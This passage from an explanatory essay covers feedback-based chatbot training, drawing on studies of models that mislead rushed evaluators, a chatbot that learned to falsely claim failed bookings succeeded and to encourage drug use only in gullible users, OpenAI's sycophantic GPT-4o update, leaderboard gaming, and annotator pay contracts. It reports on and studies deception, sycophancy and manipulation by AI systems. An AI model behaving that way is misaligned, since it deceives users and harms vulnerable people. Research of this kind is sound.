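Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained story model invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, and even its incorrect programs could pass all the tests the students thought of.

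The evaluators failed because they had limited time and knowledge, not because they were careless. Those judging stories earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540 before training.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given no story at all. The model being trained therefore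 had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward depended on how plausible its answers sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in the table's first row with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to incomplete stories, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not correct the other two set-ups or repeat the study with people, so the improved model's remaining errors may also be more persuasive.

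Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled, but by a model whose training most developers would consider broken. The corrected run counts against the general complaint about immediate approval. Its reward model was trained on ordinary preferences, with no information about later outcomes, yet using it made the answers much more accurate once the relevant facts were available.

### Two users in a hundred

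Training on users' votes carries an extra risk, because the chatbot can learn something from the conversation about the person who will vote. In an older study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models.

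In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to vote down answers that mentioned it. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking, or to discourage the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The false report wins immediate approval, but the user is worse off later, on arriving at the airport without a ticket.

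In another test, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some were gullible or dependent and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded it for sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

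Safety examples did little to prevent this in the therapy test, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The experiment shows that a common kind of training can teach a model to identify and exploit such users, if they exist and vote this way. It can't show how many real users are like this, because the researchers wrote the gullible characters themselves. Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it.

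The best evidence about real users comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over personal decisions, for instance by scripting every message to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

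The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms. But they did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had already acted against their own values or judgement. Some of these users had sent messages the chatbot wrote and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The rate of thumbs-up ratings was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

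The distinction between E and U predicts this pattern. Ratings fell when users had discovered the damage and stayed high when they hadn't. The pattern also suggests that waiting won't correct every rating, because someone who still believes in a conspiracy after a month will still be grateful. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who seek reassurance may be generous raters.

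In an Anthropic experiment, selecting answers with a reward model neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful answers by much. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference, then kept the answer that scored highest on a reward model of the kind used in training. The reward model favored honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' preference for deferential answers without reversing it. A developer that gives users' raw votes more weight runs a larger risk, as OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests.

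### Judging after the outcome

In hindsight feedback, an evaluator judges an answer after seeing its consequences. Liang and colleagues simulated those consequences instead of waiting for them. A language model played a shopper who talked to a chatbot and decided whether to buy. The same model was then shown whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, and it chose the better of two such episodes. They trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices, and trained a second chatbot on choices made before the outcome was known.

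In the simulations, training on immediate choices steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. Results for restaurant recommendations and course advice were similar. The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who shopped for an item with a required feature and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether they had got such an item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
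|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The more honest chatbot lost only 0.05 points of immediate approval (first row), which is favorable for developers. People's immediate ratings of it also correlated with their true utility, whereas ratings of the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. Immediate approval can therefore indicate how much an honest chatbot benefits users, but it can stop doing so once a chatbot has been trained to exploit it.

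The experiment makes hindsight look somewhat more necessary than it is. The chatbot could see a table of every item's features, but the shopper could not. An annotator with the same table would have caught the false claim about 8K immediately, without simulating a purchase. Hindsight matters more for advice such as whether to open a café, because no such table exists.

But a simulator is also less reliable there. Suppose opening a café increases the owner's utility by 10 units if it survives and reduces it by 20 if it fails. If half of all such cafés fail, encouraging someone to open one is worth −5 on average. A simulator that estimates the survival rate at 80% calculates a value of +4 instead, and rewards the chatbot for the encouragement.

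Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, provided the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot then can't get a higher reward by making the user too hopeful. This is an advantage over an annotator whose forecast the chatbot can influence, but it removes only the reward for overselling. The café owner still loses money if the simulator is too optimistic. The method requires computing time instead of extra wages, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

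### Asking again two weeks later

Developers could instead ask real users how things turned out. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, randomly assigning them to discuss hobbies (the control group) or a problem with their health, career or relationships. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

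Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their well-being was lower than the control group's straight after the conversation, but the groups did not differ at the second survey. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more than chatbots that avoided one, but brought no benefit to their emotional or social health after a month. Immediate reactions alone would have made the advice look harmful and the relationship-seeking chatbots look beneficial.

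Neither study used participants' later answers to train a model, and doing so would be difficult. A person's well-being depends on far more than one chat. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two chatbots, a developer would need about 1,600 people for each. It could recruit that many for a test before release, but not for every pair of responses. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed members of a paid research panel, and ordinary users would probably reply much less often.

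### Learning from what users do next

The user's next message can provide hindsight without taking extra human time. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses this message instead of a vote. If a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question with an essay and the user complains, the method gives the complaint to the model and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the essay. Training then discourages the words that became less likely. The method captures only problems that users notice and mention during the chat, so it would miss a false report that a booking succeeded if the user discovered the error later.

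Records of users' behaviour can cover a longer period than immediate ratings. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests that a model could learn from purchases, returns, edits and cancellations, though it is an open question whether this works over long periods. For systems that learn from users' verdicts, the paper recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist.

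A returned television is good evidence of bad advice, but a user may keep a bad television only because returning it is too much trouble. Records also favour advice that leads to no action. If the chatbot talks a traveller out of a trip, the traveller never cancels anything, so the records would not show the manipulation in the booking test. Collecting such records also requires the developer to follow users beyond the conversation, which many users won't want.

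### Experts with time to check

When the facts already exist but take time to find, changing who judges the answer makes more sense than waiting. In Wen and colleagues' story task, three to five readers per question provided the correct answers, with no time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained the model directly on correctness, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

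Such checking is slow because each of these stories takes about 15 minutes to read. Three to five readers need 45 to 75 minutes in total, compared with three minutes for a quick verdict. They spend less time per question if they answer several questions about the same story. Developers can also reserve slow checks for answers where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about drug doses, and for persuasive answers to difficult questions. Paying for careful checking helps only if the evaluators also get the time and documents they need.

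Given an afternoon, an expert can check whether a café needs a licence and whether its budget adds up, and can mark down an answer that hides either problem. But the expert can only forecast whether enough customers will come, and a chatbot can learn to make experts too optimistic about that as well.

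## What developers and data vendors gain from the feedback they choose

A developer decides whether to pay an expert for an afternoon's work, pay a crowd worker for three minutes, or rely on the thumbs-up ratings that users give for free. It also decides how much each kind of feedback counts, what annotators are told to reward, and when the next model must be ready. Users depend on these decisions but can't see them, so the developer acts as their agent, even though it is the principal when it hires annotators.

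A developer's interests overlap a good deal with those of its users, because people tend to leave a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. The table shows where their interests diverge.

| What the developer gains | Why users may gain too | Where the interests diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and retention | People return because the answers help | People also return for flattery, or because the first answer didn't work |
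| Subscriptions | People renew a tool that saves them time | People may renew for company when seeing friends would do them more good |
| Advertising | It pays for free access | Longer chats have room for more advertisements, and advertisers want recommendations |
| Leaderboard rank | Voters often prefer the more useful answer | Voters leave before learning whether the advice works |
| Cheap feedback | Lower costs can mean lower prices | Users can click before they have checked anything |
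| Speed | Improvements arrive sooner | Asking people weeks later how things turned out delays the release |

Developers who charge a flat monthly fee have less reason to prolong conversations than those who rely on advertising, because each extra answer uses computing time and brings in no extra money.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trained the update and why it decided to release it.

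OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

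Changes that look harmless on their own can add up, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If clicks have 30% of the weight, the frank answer's combined score is higher by 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. With β at 0.05 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the frank answer 77% of the time. If three changes each move another 5 percentage points of weight to clicks, any one of them alone reduces that share to 60%, and all three together reduce it to 23%.

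The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other people's. The users who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, yet no test before release measured it. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

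The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users weren't told why the chatbot had become more enthusiastic.

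OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain even small updates. The first account also includes a plan to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would improve on counting clicks, but it still wouldn't catch falsehoods that users go on believing. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

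### What OpenAI did next

Users' preferences played a larger part in training GPT-4o than a single added signal would suggest. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. They may still have become more useful, since a clearer explanation can help someone even if it is no more accurate.

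Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025. They said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, the company announced that it would let its chatbots have more "personality". In December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to delay work on advertising so they could improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Business Today (2026) reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, while its rival Anthropic had publicly committed to keeping its chatbot ad-free.

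That month, some users begged Altman not to shut GPT-4o down. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered such users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people can now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These controls are a sensible way to deal with differences in taste, provided a warmer setting doesn't also make the chatbot agree with more falsehoods. Meanwhile, Cox's documents show that OpenAI's contractors have been training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

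The company also faces a growing number of lawsuits. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven in California, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about sycophancy, according to an Associated Press story summarised in 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*. This allegation concerns the model's original release, almost a year before the April update.

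Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Florida had sued in June, and Texas has since accused the company of releasing a chatbot that is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The complaint in another case, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to kill him, and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

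### Motive or mistake?

OpenAI describes the April update as a measurement mistake, saying it wanted a better model but its tests couldn't detect the fault. The states describe sycophancy as a way to keep people using the product. The good A/B results and the decision to release the update fit both explanations.

The quick rollback fits a mistake somewhat better than a deliberate choice, since a company that wanted flattery to increase usage had little reason to withdraw it after four days. But users were complaining publicly, so withdrawing it may also have been good business. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. This makes it harder to call the problem unforeseeable,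 although OpenAI could not tell from strange emails which reward signal to change.

Internal records could settle much of the question. If OpenAI trained versions with different weights on users' clicks, the records would show how flattery and usage changed with the weight, and which of the two determined the company's choice. A commercial motive would be the better explanation if staff predicted that both flattery and usage would rise and the company went ahead for the usage. A mistake would be the better explanation if nobody predicted this and the company would have rejected the update if it had had a sycophancy test. Plaintiffs can demand such records, and they may come out in the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) described the suit in July as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

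OpenAI's later releases are also evidence. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy, so if it released a model that failed the test but increased usage, it couldn't say it had overlooked the problem.

A company's mistakes can also suit its business without anyone intending it. Suppose its engineers produce 100 flawed updates, of which 50 make the chatbot too flattering and 50 make it too curt. Users dislike curtness, so the company rejects 45 of the curt updates after A/B tests. Users like flattery, so it rejects only 5 of the flattering ones. Of the 50 flawed updates it releases, 45 are too flattering, even though the engineers made equal numbers of both mistakes. So even if nobody at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, its incentives could still have helped produce one.

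### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers also compete for votes in public. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and the press and the industry follow the ranking closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 2 million such contests, covering 243 models. It found that a few developers were privately testing many unreleased versions and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

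To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These gaps affect a model's rank more than its users' experience. On the usual Elo scale, a 17-point lead means winning 52% of contests, and a 38-point lead 55%.

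LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With a margin of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

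Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which is inconsistent. LMArena objected that the simulated spread of scores was arbitrary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

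New votes correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the real advantage a developer gains by tailoring a model to Arena's voters. That advantage matters more for users. Meta, for example, entered a special version of Llama 4 in Arena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly released version.

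LMArena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if private tests help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair defence when voters can tell which answer is better, but it is weaker for medical questions, where they often can't.

Arena also supplies training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with prompts like Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

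Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them. But it now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This addresses scores that are high by chance, but developers can still tailor models to voters.

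### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training a model only on whether an audience prefers its messages. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message the majority chose. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict what each member of the audience thought.

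The researchers trained on 1,024 subjects per task and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
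| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one pitch, a model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't catch this. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

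The paper's best-known figures make the effect look larger. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This makes the simulated audience more credible, at least for sales. But the two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so the experiment is better evidence about training for approval than about competition between companies. Competition may lead a developer to start such training, but a monopolist that used it could expect the same falsehoods.

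### When honesty pays

Developers also have selfish reasons to build honest models. The most important is probably the need to keep business customers, who will notice many of a chatbot's mistakes when they use it to write code or check invoices, and can switch to a competitor. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was gaining ground with such customers as the "safer, more predictable" provider. Anthropic's promise to stay free of advertisements also serves its business, because the company has built advertising campaigns around its differences from OpenAI.

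Business customers and users sometimes want different things. A shop may insist that a chatbot be honest about the shop's accounts but still prefer one that talks shoppers out of refunds.

Concern for its reputation helped push OpenAI to correct the GPT-4o update within days, because the model's flattery was crude enough for users to notice and mock. Subtler flattery might have lasted much longer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the update, but the company had no test to enforce that standard.

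Liability deters harm best when the harm is severe and traceable to a conversation. The prospect of paying damages to several states and bereaved families gives OpenAI a strong reason to prevent such cases, but much less reason to worry about a user who spends two years on a bad novel because ChatGPT praised the first chapter.

### The vendor in between

Data vendors have reason to care about quality because they sell human expertise, and a customer who pays for it but receives a chatbot's work may not come back. Vendors therefore monitor annotators' screens and forbid them to use AI. But a vendor that depends on the customer's approval gains only from quality the customer can see.

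Suppose a vendor sells rubrics for $100 each. A second expert could review each one for $15 and would find a serious fault in one out of five. If the customer notices only a quarter of these faults and refuses to pay for those rubrics, skipping the review costs the vendor an average of 0.2 × 0.25 × $100 = $5 per rubric but saves the $15 fee, leaving the vendor $10 better off. The review is worth paying for only if the customer notices at least three-quarters of the faults, or if the vendor fears losing the next contract.

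The vendor also has little reason to tell a customer that its guidelines are bad for users, because the customer will accept a rubric that follows them and may reject one that quietly corrects them.

A vendor that bills by the hour with a fixed margin earns more when work takes longer, whereas one that charges a fixed price per item earns more when annotators hurry. Few contracts are public, but the shrinking target times that workers described fit per-item pricing better. In 凤凰网's Chinese version of Dzieza's feature, almost every interviewee also reports that pay at Mercor fell as projects went on. On a later project, Katya had to write the same kind of rubrics as on her first and also make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. The workers could not tell whether these changes came from the vendor's pursuit of profit or a customer's tighter budget.

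Mercor has worked for the competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it gives projects code names and forbids workers to reveal a customer's identity even to colleagues. Serving rivals gives a vendor a reason to keep quality high, because if it is caught selling bad data to one developer, it could lose the others as well. But if the same annotators work for several developers, their habits and mistakes can end up in several chatbots, and users who see the same error in two chatbots' answers may take it for independent confirmation. Secrecy also makes careful work harder, because an annotator who doesn't know what a model is for must guess what its users need.

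Even the vendor's own records can understate how long tasks take. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, was so afraid of being dropped for slowness that he turned off the monitoring software while he read instructions. When he ran over the target time, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. If a task takes five hours and people like Chris record four, four hours will look like enough, and the vendor can offer the next customer faster delivery.

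## Paying annotators for quality

Hourly pay rewards time worked, and a fixed price per comparison rewards speed. To reward care, a developer has to check the labels, but it can afford to check only some of them. Liu and colleagues, who modelled careless annotators as flipping coins, also calculated how much a developer loses by having to rely on such checks.

### A contract for care

The annotator chooses η, the share of pairs to judge carefully, and receives pay w. The two parties' utilities are

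annotator: G(w) − E(η)

developer: μ(η) − w

where G is what the money is worth to the annotator, E is the cost of the effort, and μ is what the labels are worth to the developer. Extra care never gets cheaper for the annotator as η rises, and never gets more valuable to the developer. Annotators are also risk-averse, so they would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150. They turn the job down if it leaves them worse off than their next best option.

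In the ideal benchmark, the developer can see the annotator's level of care, η, so it names the level it wants and pays just enough for the annotator to accept. That level is usually below 1 because the last bit of care costs more than it is worth. It is about 0.94 in one simulation, with the functions Liu and colleagues chose.

In the attainable benchmark, the developer sees only the results of n checks. It announces how those results will determine pay, and the annotator then picks the η that suits them best. The developer's utility is lower than in the ideal case, and a good contract should keep this shortfall small.

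### Checking a label that has no right answer

Developers usually check quality by having an expert label some of the same pairs and counting how often the annotator agrees. This works poorly when the two answers are close in quality. If careful judges, including the expert, prefer answer A 80% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who guesses at random agrees 50% of the time.

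Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from a somewhat careless one. On three of four public datasets, the expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. If annotators label 1,000 pairs a week, the developer might as well pay the experts to do the labelling, though it would then need a way to check their work.

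Their alternative is a self-consistency check. The annotator sees some pairs twice, and the developer counts how often the two labels match. Coin flips match half the time. Careful labels match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest wavering. With either kind of check, the chance that a label passes is

(1 + cη) / 2

For self-consistency, c is 1 − δ. For expert review, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose A. Each check gives more information about η when c is higher, so self-consistency is the better method whenever 1 − δ exceeds the value of c for expert review.

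In the 80% example, c is 0.36 for expert review and, if δ is 0.1, 0.9 for self-consistency. For an annotator who is careful 90% of the time, one repeated pair then provides as much information as about 16 expert checks. Expert review provides more information when the pairs are clear. If the annotator and the expert would each choose A 99% of the time, c for expert review rises to 0.96.

This comparison depends on why careful judges split 80 to 20. If four in five always choose A and the fifth always chooses B, a careful judge's repeated choices nearly always match. But if each judge wavers, choosing A 80% of the time, repeated choices match only 68% of the time and self-consistency loses its whole advantage. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, which suggests that some people waver a lot. Liu and colleagues set δ at just 0.02 in their main simulations of contracts.

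The check also catches only random carelessness. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes every time, as does one who pastes each pair into a chatbot that makes the same choice both times.

### A bonus or a sliding scale

Once the developer has a check, it can pay a fixed bonus to annotators who pass at least k of n checks, or use a sliding scale on which pay rises linearly with the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues proved that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with the sliding scale. No other contract makes the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n.

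The difference is large when the developer wants to get close to the ideal. To reduce the shortfall to a tenth of what it is at 100 checks, the developer would need about 1,000 checks with a sliding scale and about 5,400 with a bonus. These rates describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks, not its initial size, so they can't be used to tell which contract is better with 20 checks.

The shortfall comes from luck. Suppose judging an extra 10% of pairs carefully takes effort that an annotator values at $2. With self-consistency checks and c at 0.9, the extra care raises the expected share of matches by 4.5 percentage points, so the annotator has to earn about 44 cents for each added point to make it worthwhile. With expert review and c at 0.36, the share rises by only 1.8 points, so the annotator has to earn about $1.11 for each.

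If an annotator who is careful 90% of the time is checked 25 times, luck typically raises or lowers their pay by about $2.60 under self-consistency and $10.50 under expert review. A risk-averse annotator wants compensation for this risk, roughly in proportion to the variance in pay, which is inversely proportional to the number of checks. An annotator who cared only about average pay would want no such compensation, and a single check would be enough.

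A bonus shrinks the shortfall more slowly because annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark. Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in *Monitoring with Rich Data* (2023) that if workers can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the shortfall with a bonus falls exponentially as checks are added. Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs twice, always gives the same label to a pair when careful, and gets the bonus if at least 80 pairs match. An annotator who is careful with 90% of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest will match on about 95 and almost certainly pass, while one who flips a coin every time will match on about 50 and almost certainly fail. If those were the only two options, the test would rarely give the wrong result, and more checks would soon remove the remaining risk.

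But the annotator can be careful with only 76% of the pairs. About 88 then match, which still earns the bonus about 99% of the time with much less effort. With 1,000 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 800, the annotator can be careful with only 66% and still pass about 99% of the time. With a more accurate test, annotators can work closer to the pass mark, so some still miss it through bad luck. The developer can raise the mark to get more careful work, but it still has to compensate annotators for that risk.

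These results come from theorems and simulations. Real annotators may not know their own η, let alone calculate how far they can lower it.

### Golden questions

A developer can mix test items whose answers it already knows into the annotators' work, instead of asking an expert afterwards. Surveys and crowdsourcing projects have long used such golden questions, but most pairs of chatbot answers have no known winner. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for them. The answer must be near-certain, because a careful annotator could honestly choose the other answer in a close pair and lose the bonus. The question must also look ordinary, because annotators who can spot the tests need to be careful only with those.

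They use a reward model to find such questions. The candidates are the unlabelled pairs on which the model predicts people's choice most confidently, and human experts can remove any that look doubtful. When they tested this on six public datasets, the model's 10% most confident predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time on most of them. They recommend using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because a very small set is easier to game.

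They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person picked the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. In one golden question, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media, and one answer advised against it while the other suggested posting hurtful comments. Half the participants saw the golden questions unaltered, and the other half saw them with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base payment by getting both golden questions right.

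| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The unaltered questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better, but this is weak evidence. With seven pairs per person, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two gaps by about 5 points, and the observed difference is 4. The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it can show that golden questions help identify careful annotators, but not that paying for correct answers makes anyone more careful.

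Near-certain questions are also easy, so an annotator can reject every obviously nasty answer at a glance, guess on the close pairs, and collect the whole bonus. If the reward model used to select golden questions favours long answers, the longer answer will tend to win in those questions, and annotators who just pick the longer answer will pass. The experts who screen the candidates can prevent this if they know to look for it.

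Annotators can reduce their effort until they only just reach the pass mark on golden questions, as they can with repeated pairs. The researchers still favor a pass mark in one respect, because it gives the developer clearer control over how much care annotators take. With a sliding scale, annotators stop taking more care once the extra pay isn't worth the effort, and the developer can predict that point only if it knows how they weigh effort against pay.

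### Paying raters for matching reports

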